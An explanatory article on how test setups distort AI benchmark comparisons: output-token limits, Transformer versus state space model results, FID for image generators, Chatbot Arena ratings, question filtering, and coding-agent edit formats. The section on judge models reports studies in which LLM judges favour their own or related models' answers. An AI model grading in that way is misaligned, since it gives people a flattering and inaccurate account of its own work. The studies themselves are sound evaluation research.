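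A limit on output tokens is more likely to hurt models that reason at length. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit for DeepScaleR and two sizes of R1-Distill on three benchmarks, and found that low limits badly reduced scores, by amounts that depended on the model and the benchmark. Developers have used very different limits in their published tests: 3,000 tokens for Oat-Zero, 3,072 for LIMR, and 32,768 for R1-Distill and DeepScaleR.

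The lower limits had little effect on the scores of models based on Qwen2.5-Math, because Hochlehnert and colleagues gave such models only 4,096 tokens anyway. The score of a model that often writes more than 10,000 tokens would fall much further under the same limits. A tight limit could also favour L1, a version of R1-Distill trained to write shorter solutions, even though L1 did no better than the original on the AIME when both had plenty of tokens.

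Some long solutions would still be wrong with a higher limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer solutions were more often wrong even when the model had finished them, probably in part because harder problems take longer. A limit can be fair if the test compares what models achieve at a given cost, but in a test of mathematical ability alone, it penalises a model for the length of its working.

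## Transformers and state space models: two tests that pointed opposite ways

Nearly all the language models in the earlier examples are Transformers. State space models are a rival design that needs less computation for long inputs. They looked far better than Transformers on one benchmark and far worse on another. In both cases the gap nearly vanished when researchers changed the training or the question format.

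### Looking back or keeping a summary

A Transformer's attention layers compare the current token with every earlier one, give each a weight, and add up their contents in proportion. This lets the model retrieve an exact word from thousands of tokens earlier. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, and the memory needed to write each new token grows as the text gets longer.

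A state space model reads the tokens in order and keeps only a *state*, a set of numbers whose size never changes. In its simplest form, it updates the state like this:

> new state = A × old state + B × input
>
> output = C × new state

An input from *k* steps ago reaches the current output with a weight of C × Aᵏ × B. If A is 0.9 and B and C are 1, that weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100. Real models use large grids of numbers instead of single ones, and S4, a state space model from 2022, starts training with values chosen to make old inputs fade slowly. In the later Mamba and Mamba-2, the numbers depend on the input, so the model can keep information from some tokens and ignore others. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but anything the model will need later has to fit in its fixed-size state.

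### Long Range Arena

Long Range Arena has six tasks, with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 characters, symbols or pixels. A model has to calculate the result of nested operations, judge whether a film review is positive, decide whether one research paper cites another, name the object in a small picture, and say whether a dashed line connects two dots, with separate tasks for small and large pictures. It receives each picture as a single row of pixels, with no information about which pixels were above or below others.

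The plain Transformer averaged 53.7% on these tasks and S4 averaged 86.1%. Many researchers cited the Transformer's poor result as a reason to develop new designs. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that the poor result came from how the model was trained. Researchers had started every model from random values and trained it only on labelled examples, whereas Transformers in practical use first learn to predict large amounts of unlabelled data.

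Amos and colleagues added such a stage, called *self-pretraining*, without adding any data. The model first learned to predict either hidden parts of the task's own training inputs or the next token in them. They hid 15% of the characters in the text tasks and half the pixels in the picture tasks. They then trained the model on the labels as usual.

| Average over six tasks | From scratch | After self-pretraining |
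|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.3% (hidden tokens), 81.8% (next token) |
| Transformer, larger | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

S4's lead over the larger Transformer shrank from 11.8 points to less than 1, so the setup accounted for about 11 points of that lead. The rise from 53.7% to 74.3% should be counted separately, because the larger Transformer also encoded token positions better. That part of the original gap came at least partly from testing a weaker Transformer.

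Self-pretraining takes extra computation, so the gains might have come from longer training. To check this, the researchers fixed the total number of passes through the data for two tasks and used a fifth of those passes for self-pretraining.

| | Pictures, from scratch | Pictures, a fifth on self-pretraining | Reviews, from scratch | Reviews, a fifth on self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75.0% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 90.2% |
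| S4 | 87.8% | 87.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% |

S4's lead over the Transformer on the pictures fell from 12.8 points to 2.7. On the reviews, S4 went from leading by 8.4 points to trailing by 0.7. The Transformer also stayed ahead there when self-pretraining took up two or three fifths of the passes. More training on the labels would probably not have helped the Transformer, since most models trained from scratch already fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did badly on new ones.

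S4 gained little from self-pretraining because its carefully chosen starting values already suited the tasks. Self-pretraining raised the score of a simpler state space model with random starting values from 55.0% to 80.5% on four of the tasks.

The tasks also depend less on distant information than the benchmark's name suggests. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks in which each layer could combine a character only with its nearest neighbours. A four-layer network using three neighbours on either side scored 90.6% on the reviews, level with the best published model. But on the small version of the dashed-line task, even with 30 neighbours on either side, the network reached only 72.3%, where guessing gives 50% and the best model scored 96.0%.

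Miralles-González and colleagues also closed the gap without a separate pretraining stage. They altered the training pictures, shuffled the numbers in lists when the order did not affect the answer, and had the models fill in hidden characters while learning the labels. The Transformer's average score, excluding the largest picture task, rose from 65.0% to 85.7%, while S4's rose from 84.0% to 84.2%. For the dashed lines, they also used easier examples that other researchers usually leave out, so this comparison did not hold the training data constant.

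Learning well from few examples is useful to anyone who has little data and cannot pretrain, but Long Range Arena was meant to measure a different ability. S4 also needs fewer computing resources than the Transformer on long inputs. On a version of the dashed-line task with 65,536 pixels, S4 reached 87.1% after self-pretraining, while Amos and colleagues found the Transformer too computationally demanding to run.

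Researchers still use the benchmark in its original form. *LUNA* (2025) follows the official training settings, *FLARE* (2025) lists the plain Transformer at 57.5% on five tasks, and *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) introduces the benchmark by saying that Transformers often struggle with distant connections. These papers mainly compare versions of attention, and such rankings change easily. Dehghani and colleagues compared eleven Transformer variants and found that leaving out a single task could put any of three models first.

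Scores also vary widely among state space models. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists S4 at 84.0% and Mamba at 66.4% on five of the tasks, using figures from an earlier paper. Yet developers went on to build Mamba, rather than S4, into large language models.

### Knowing the answer and choosing its letter

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer and learning settings. Mamba-2 averaged 68.6% on five common tests of language and everyday knowledge, slightly more than the Transformer's 67.9%. The Transformer did much better on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples and lettered answer options. It scored 46.3%, while Mamba-2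 scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% that guessing would give.

The researchers then asked the same questions in two other ways. In one, they kept the options in the prompt but scored each answer in full. The other was the cloze format, which leaves the options out.

| MMLU, five worked examples | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options listed, letter scored | 46.3% | 29.2% | 17.1 |
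| Options listed, full answer scored | 46.6% | 30.7% | 16.0 |
| Cloze format | 39.2% | 38.2% | 1.1 |

The setup advantage is the difference between the gaps in the lettered and cloze formats:

> (46.28 − 29.19) − (39.24 − 38.17) = 17.09 − 1.07 = 16.02 points

The original Mamba showed the same pattern, trailing the Transformer by 18.3 points when answering with letters and tying with it in the cloze format. The two designs had evidently learned similar amounts, but the Mamba models could not use what they had learned when they had to choose from a list.

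Waleffe and colleagues suggest that attention is good at *routing*, which means carrying the content of each option to the position where the model must produce a letter. The Transformer seems to learn to do this from worked examples, which raised its score when answering by letter by 8 points and Mamba-2's by only 0.3.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for this routing inside trained models. An attention layer contains several *heads*, each of which weighs the earlier tokens in its own way. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head gathers the content of each option at the end of that option's line, and a head in the next layer picks out the best option and passes it to the answer. The researchers cut the model to its first 18 layers and kept only these two heads in the last two layers. It still scored 66% on MMLU. When they disabled either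 head, the score fell to about 25%, while the average on tests that score full answers stayed at 39%.

That 39% is not far above the 33% or so that guessing would give on those tests, and Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU depends more on retrieving information from the prompt than on knowledge. This may go too far, because a model can hardly get 66% on questions about law and medicine without knowing a good deal about them. Removing the later layers may have damaged its ability to judge whole answers more than its knowledge.

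The evidence for routing is stronger. Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in Mamba models, but spread over more heads and less sharply focused on the right tokens. They also built a copy of Llama out of Mamba-2 layers, each trained to imitate the layer it replaced. The copy scored 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. Restoring the attention layer that contains the head that picks the option raised the score to 50%, while most other layers, when restored individually, made little difference or lowered it.

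Mamba-2 also improved with more training. After 3.5 trillion tokens it scored 48.7% on lettered MMLU with five examples, 1.4 points behind the Transformer, and with no examples it led the Transformer, 47.3% to 45.7%. The longer run used larger batches and a higher learning rate, so the extra data may not be the only cause of the improvement. But Transformers such as OLMo also take time to learn to answer by letter, and Mamba-2 may learn the format later.

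### The phone book

More training helped much less on another task that Waleffe and colleagues used. They gave the models a list of invented names and phone numbers, followed by two worked examples, and then asked for one person's number. The Transformer was almost always right with lists of up to about 4,000 tokens, the longest texts in its training. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, Mamba-2 was still unreliable on lists longer than about 1,000 tokens.

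The wrong numbers usually shared several digits with the correct one, in the right places, so the state held an approximate record of the list. When the list comes before the question, a model with a fixed-size state has to store every number exactly, which gets harder as the list grows. A Transformer can look up the number after the question appears.

When the researchers named the person before showing the list, the Mamba models handled longer lists but still failed before 4,000 tokens. Putting the name first therefore did not close the gap with the transformers, whereas the cloze format did on MMLU. The phone book test measures exact recall from the prompt, as its makers intended, and the Mamba models were worse at this than the transformers. Waleffe and colleagues expect that training on the task itself would help, but they did not try it.

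### Small recall tests

Researchers often study exact recall with much smaller models and artificial sequences. In *associative recall*, a model is given pairs such as "A 6 I 9 C 7" and must output 7 when C appears again. Earlier work had suggested that state space models could do this only if the width of their state was about equal to the length of the sequence.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that the choice of learning rates had exaggerated the problem. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model. Two-layer transformers succeeded over a wide range of rates, but Mamba succeeded only in a narrow band, which the earlier experiments could miss because they tried only a few rates. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width.

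The shape of the network mattered as well. On a related test of copying a sequence, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared models with equal numbers of parameters:

| Model, 150 million parameters | Layers | Width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Mamba, deeper | 24 | 1,024 | 16% |
| Mamba, wider | 12 | 1,408 | 100% |

Matching the models' sizes by adding layers would misleadingly suggest that Mamba cannot copy. A comparison of single-layer models would unfairly favour Mamba, because on associative recall one attention layer scored 2% and one Mamba layer 99%.

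It isn't clear how general the learning-rate problem is. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that pure state space models tolerated a wide range of rates in its own code, though some models that added a little attention did not. The problem also doesn't easily explain the phone-book results, since Mamba-2 failed that test after both of two training runs whose peak learning rates differed by a factor of three.

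A failure may also come from a part of the model other than the state. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba had trouble matching a sequence with its reverse, such as 1234 with 4321, which a Transformer did easily. They traced this to a small convolution that blends neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. Letting the tokens bypass the convolution, with information about their positions, greatly improved the results.

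### Models that combine both

Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it scored 53.6% on lettered MMLU, 3.5 points more than the Transformer, and beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests. It handled phone books of up to 5,500 tokens without mistakes. Bick and colleagues found that another hybrid, Zamba2-7B, relied on its few attention layers for routing. Disabling a handful of heads in those layers cut its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9% but left its scores on knowledge tests unchanged.

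The choice of test can still change which hybrid looks best. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* compares two versions of associative recall, and the best arrangement of layers differs between them.

It can also reverse the order of a hybrid and a Transformer. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two passages, and two collections of long-text tests, LongBench and RULER, hide those passages among irrelevant ones. Waleffe and colleagues ran both on versions of their models adapted to 16,000 tokens:

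| HotpotQA | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 48.6 | 42.2 |
| RULER | 37.3 | 44.0 |

The hybrid trailed the Transformer by 6.4 points on LongBench and led it by 6.8 on RULER. LongBench adds random passages from Wikipedia, while RULER adds passages from HotpotQA itself. The researchers suspect that unrelated documents interfere with the Mamba-2 layers, but the two benchmarks also score the answers differently.

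The prompts may have contributed too. On a similar test, with small changes in wording, an earlier version of the hybrid scored anywhere from 10.6 to 16.2 points, while the Transformer's score ranged only from 15.3 to 17.7. According to Waleffe and colleagues, the LongBench prompts had been optimised for Transformers.

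## Models that pick the questions or grade the answers

A fixed rule can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer, but not whether a picture looks real or an explanation is helpful. When a rule isn't enough, researchers often use another neural network to grade the answers. Some also use models to remove questions that are too easy. In both cases, the extra model can give some of the tested systems an advantage.

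### Grading pictures

Two kinds of image generator have competed for years. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. Researchers have mostly compared them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), on which lower is better. They calculate it as follows:

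1. They run 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection.
2. For each picture, they record 2,048 numbers (*features*) from one of the network's last layers.
3. For each set of pictures, they work out the average of every feature, μ, and a table of how the features vary together, Σ.
4. They measure how far apart the real set (*r*) and the generated set (*g*) are:

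> FID = ‖μ(r) − μ(g)‖² + Tr[Σ(r) + Σ(g) − 2(Σ(r)Σ(g))^½]

Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. With only one feature, the formula would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones had 6 and 1.5, the FID would be 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. FID therefore depends on variety as well as realism, since a generator that made one perfect picture over and over would have too little spread.

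The result also depends on which image features Inception-V3 detects, and that model was trained only to tell ImageNet's categories apart. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of a picture affected the distance most. These were typically outside the face in portraits, and were usually a single object rather than the whole room in pictures of bedrooms.

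The same researchers compared FID with human judgement. They took 41 generators, trained on four collections of pictures, and recruited 1,036 paid participants, at least 25 for each generator. Each participant judged 40 practice pictures and then 200 test pictures, one at a time, as real or fake. They knew that half of the test pictures were real, and they learned the right answer after each guess. The score was the human error rate, the share of pictures that people misjudged, so a generator whose pictures nobody could tell from real ones would score 50%.

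| Pictures | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate | Distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% | 548 |
| Bedrooms | ADM-dropout | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% | 60 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% | 215 |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% | 112 |
| Faces | StyleNAT | GAN | 2.11 | 30% | 229 |
| Faces | LDM | Diffusion | 8.11 | 19% | 227 |

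Diffusion-Projected GAN, which is a GAN despite its name, had the best (lowest) FID of the eight bedroom generators, yet people were much better at spotting its fakes than those made by ADM-dropout, a diffusion model. Diffusion models fooled people most on three of the four image collections and were level with GANs on the fourth, which contained faces. The diffusion model DiT-XL-2 did have the best FID on ImageNet (2.80), so FID did not underrate every diffusion model.

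For the last column, Stein and colleagues kept the formula and the pictures but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied collection of images without category labels. The resulting scores are on a different scale from FID, so only the rankings can be compared. This change alone put both GANs that had led on bedrooms and ImageNet behind the diffusion models.

The evidence suggests that a lack of variety does not explain diffusion models' worse FID scores, although people judged only realism and so would not have penalised it. GigaGAN had a better FID than most diffusion models on ImageNet, even though its pictures within each category were less varied. The researchers also found no generators copying training pictures pixel for pixel, except on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny images.

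DINOv2 may not be neutral either. Stein and colleagues recommended it partly because its scores matched their participants' judgements, so that match is weak evidence that it ranks other generators correctly. On faces, it scored LDM slightly better than StyleNAT, although people mistook StyleNAT's pictures for real ones far more often than LDM's. This one pair is a reason to repeat the human tests from time to time, though it doesn't establish a bias towards diffusion models.

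Even the method used to shrink the real portraits affects FID. StyleGAN2-ada's score rose from 4.30 to 5.30 when the team used a different method from the one its developers had used. FID also varies by chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one image model, a close relative of diffusion models, 25 times, changing only the random seeds, and generated ten sets of pictures from each copy. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining the model changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from a trained copy, so the usual practice of only regenerating the pictures misses most of the noise.

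Larger models and longer training did not reduce the standard deviation, which stayed at roughly 1–2% of the score. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. They tested only one family of models on ImageNet. If other generators vary by similar percentages, chance can't explain the gap of about 20% between the two bedroom generators, but DiT-XL-2's 4% lead over StyleGAN-XL would be borderline.

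### Judge models and their own answers

A judge model often grades written answers, either by scoring each one or by picking the better of two. It may rate its own answers highly because it is biased towards them or because they are good. To separate these explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for the answers' real quality. Another method, which doesn't need gold judgements, is to have different judges grade the same answer.

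Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four openly available families of models. Every family judged every pairing of the four, in both orders, on 194 prompts. When a model judged its own family, the text came from other models in that family, never from the judge itself. A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons it decides in that family's favour, with split verdicts counted as half.

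Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with other judges' support for the same family isolates the interaction between judge and candidate. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families also includes the strength of its own family.

| Family | Support from its own judge | The same judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family |
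|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family about 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. A comparison that ignores answer quality makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look impartial, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. The lift did not shrink when the researchers accounted for two people's blind verdicts on some of the same pairs, although the two agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled.

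Familiarity may partly explain why judges favour answers from their own model family. A judge assigned about twice the probability per token to its own family's answers as to those of other families. When Awuni and colleagues included this probability in their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else about the text could make it both easier to predict and more likely to be favoured.

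These models date from 2024, but newer ones behave similarly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All eight answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight anonymised answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed it, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Removing the list of grading criteria didn't eliminate this preference. It was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

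Researchers disagree about how much of this is self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, not because the answer is its own. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 35.2%. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 65% and 42%, which shows a real preference for its own answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

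The same objection applies in part to the doctors' questions. A model that has learned a wrong dose will give it in an answer and later approve that answer, while better-informed judges will mark it down. The effect on a leaderboard is the same as if the model preferred familiar text, since it still gives itself higher marks, but the remedy differs. A more knowledgeable judge would correct mistakes that the model makes as both writer and judge, while a preference for familiar text calls for judges from other model families.

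Other evidence also suggests that self-preference comes from the text rather than from a judge's knowledge of who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing, so judges had no style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring. When selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. On the doctors' questions, however, revealing the real model names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places.

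Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared the choices of language-model judges with those of people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve cases where a judge and an answer came from related models, the judge favoured the related model's answer more than people and unrelated judges did. Ten of the twelve judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that a bias connected with length persisted in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as judges, although the tendency to favour whichever answer came first had almost disappeared.

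Biased grading does not necessarily change how models rank. In *GAUGE* (2026), which tests agents in conversation with simulated users, an Anthropic judge rated Claude agents 0.75 points higher relative to other agents than an OpenAI judge did, on a seven-point scale, but the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The results of individual comparisons are less reliable. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge related to one of the models being compared reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

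### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Human voters have no model family to favour, and for several years the best-known ranking of chatbots has relied on them. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

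> log-odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B

On the scale the site publishes, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decided votes.

Length and layout influence people as well. In August 2024 the operators added a term to the equation for differences in style:

> log-odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Style covers the length of a reply and its use of headings, bold type and lists. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient about eight times that of lists, the next largest. When style was taken into account, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction can go too far, because a longer reply sometimes wins by containing more of what the voter needed. Which ranking is fairer depends on whether the reader counts presentation as part of a good answer.

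A developer who knows what voters like can also train for it. In April 2025 Meta announced a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released was later ranked around 32nd.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, discusses that episode. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. The researchers found that a few developers could test many private versions before a launch and publish only the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 openly available models together had received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a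 test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Testing many versions raises a developer's best score even if the versions are all equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. The operators replied that *The Leaderboard Illusion* contained factual errors and that its simulations wrongly treated a developer's versions as equally good. They said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, that private testing was open to others too, and that submitting more versions is not unfair to others.

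Their point about the simulations is reasonable, since versions do differ and picking the best one can yield a better model. New votes after release would also gradually correct a score that started high by luck. But a developer with 27 chances to find out what Arena voters like still has an advantage over a smaller one with one or two. Its model would be better at pleasing those voters, which may or may not carry over to other users.

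### Keeping the questions a model missed

A model can influence a ranking before anyone has answered a question. Benchmark makers who want a hard test often try each candidate question on an existing model and keep only those it gets wrong. Suppose that models A and B both answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. The makers filter with A:

| | All 1,000 questions | The 400 that A missed |
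|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 correct (60%) | 0 correct (0%) |
| Model B | 600 correct (60%) | 240 correct (60%) |

B does as well as before, because A's mistakes are unrelated to which questions B finds hard. A now appears useless, though it would score exactly zero only if it gave the same answers again. With the usual variation between runs, it would get a few right.

In reality, some questions are hard for every model. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of getting each of 500 easy questions right, and a 30% chance for each of 500 hard ones. A misses about 50 easy and 350 hard questions. B gets about 45 of those easy ones and 105 of those hard ones right, which is 37.5% of the 400. If A's misses were pure chance, A would also score 37.5% on a second attempt and have no handicap. The handicap comes from mistakes that A makes every time and B does not.

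Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used 18 models, one at a time, to filter existing language tests. Stronger filtering models left harder questions, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. In smaller experiments on tests written to make a particular model fail, that model's score fell more than the others'. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A model can fail a question because the official answer is wrong, so filtering by failure tends to keep flawed questions as well as hard ones.

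Having a model write the questions seems to bias the results less. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models from several companies write almost 17,000 questions, then gave the usable ones to a panel of models. Some models did better on questions written by their own model family and others did worse, but the differences were usually modest. The researchers did not select questions based on whether a particular model failed them.

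Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult academic questions from 2025, used AI models to filter its questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created it, tested each proposed question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong, while the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed for lucky guesses. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 went on to human reviewers.

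On the finished exam, these four models scored between about 3% and 8%. The filter partly caused these low scores, so they are a poor measure of how little the models knew. If models' errors had been independent, an equally able model that was not used in the filter would have scored far higher. DeepSeek-R1 was such a model, but it scored only 8.5% on the questions without pictures, about the same as o1. The filter therefore seems to have selected questions that were hard for all models of that generation more than questions that only those four happened to get wrong.

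None of the four is still a leading model, so the direct handicap matters little in practice. An indirect one could remain if newer models repeat their predecessors' mistakes, for instance because a company reuses training data. It would affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about equally, since all three had models in the filter, but could favour developers who had none, such as DeepSeek or xAI. The result for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that any advantage was small even in 2025. It has probably shrunk since, as the best models now answer most of the exam's questions correctly.

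Wrong official answers matter more as scores rise, because they limit how high any model can score. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. To measure any remaining handicap, researchers would need the questions the filter removed. If a company's models did unusually well on those questions compared with its rivals' models, but not on the exam itself, that would show the filter had put the company at a disadvantage.

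## Coding agents: editing tools and harnesses

A coding agent gets a task, such as repairing a fault in a program, and works through it in many steps. The language model inside it can only write text, so the harness has to turn that text into actions. Each step follows the same loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a description of its tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its inputs in a fixed form.
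3. The harness checks the form, runs the tool and adds the result to the record. If the form is wrong, it adds an error message instead.
4. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools or the agent reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

A benchmark usually scores the final state of the files by running tests on them. Typical tools read, search and edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists all of these for Claude Code, the company's own harness. OpenAI's harness is Codex. Others, such as OpenHands, OpenCode and Pi, work with models from many companies. Harness designers also choose how long a command may run, what to cut when the record gets too long, and what happens after an error.

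### One edit in two formats

Suppose the file `shop.py` contains a function that adds a price to a quantity when it should multiply them. OpenAI's tool for such repairs, *apply_patch*, takes one block of text:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: shop.py
@@ def total(price, count):
-    return price + count
+    return price * count
*** End Patch
```

The line with a minus sign goes out and the line with a plus sign comes in. There are no line numbers, so the tool finds the place from the surrounding code. Claude Code uses search-and-replace, with separate fields for the old and new text:

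```
file_path:   shop.py
old_string:  return price + count
new_string:  return price * count
```

The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and the tool rejects the edit if the text occurs more than once. Anthropic also offers this kind of edit to outside developers in its *Text editor tool*.

A model can work out the right repair but write it in a form that the tool won't accept. Many models have been trained on ordinary *diffs*, which programmers use to share changes. These look much like OpenAI's format, but an ordinary diff names the file in a line such as `--- a/shop.py`, and OpenAI's published program stops with an error when a header isn't in the expected form. Similarly, if a model copies the minus sign that marks a deleted line into `old_string`, the tool will search for text that isn't in the file.

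OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 states that the company "extensively trained" the model on its own diff format, and includes the patching program used in that training. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a guide for newer models, tells developers they needn't describe the tool's inputs because "the model knows how to construct" them. This training doesn't have to make a model bad at other formats, though. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 also writes other kinds of diff well if the prompt explains them and gives examples.

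### Rejected edits

In February 2026 the security researcher Can Bölük reported in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* that xAI's Grok 4 failed on 50.7% of its patches, and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 on 46.2%, when using OpenAI's edit format. He ran 16 models with three edit formats on 180 tasks, three times each. For each task he introduced a small bug, such as a swapped operator, into a file from React, a library for building web pages. He then described the bug in plain English, and the agent succeeded if it restored the original file.

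The patch format was the worst of the three for nearly every model. The third format, Bölük's own, tags every line with a short code so that the model can refer to a line without copying it. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with the tags. Because the bugs were simple, these scores mostly measure whether edits were applied successfully. The format would matter less on a benchmark where finding the bug is the hard part.

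Newer models can also misuse an unfamiliar tool that older models from the same company use correctly. Ronacher's *Better Models* (July 2026) describes this problem in Pi, whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. The old and new text were correct in every rejected call that Ronacher inspected. Older Claude models didn't add such fields, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tried.

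The fault never appeared when Ronacher asked for an edit in a new session. He could trigger it only by using another user's records to continue that user's session, where about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. A strict mode, which appears to stop the model from writing any field the tool doesn't define, removed the failures.

Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic now trains its models inside Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the real ones, so a slightly malformed call would still complete the task and earn a reward in training. Training would then do nothing to correct the habit. Claude Code's edit tool also has one optional extra field, which might explain why the models try to add one in Pi. The hypothesis fits the evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail about its tool-use training to check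 it.

An agent can still complete a task after an edit is rejected, because the model sees the error and can try again or find another way. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult software repairs. The model came within one task of the 35 or 36 it normally solved, presumably because it edited files with shell commands instead.

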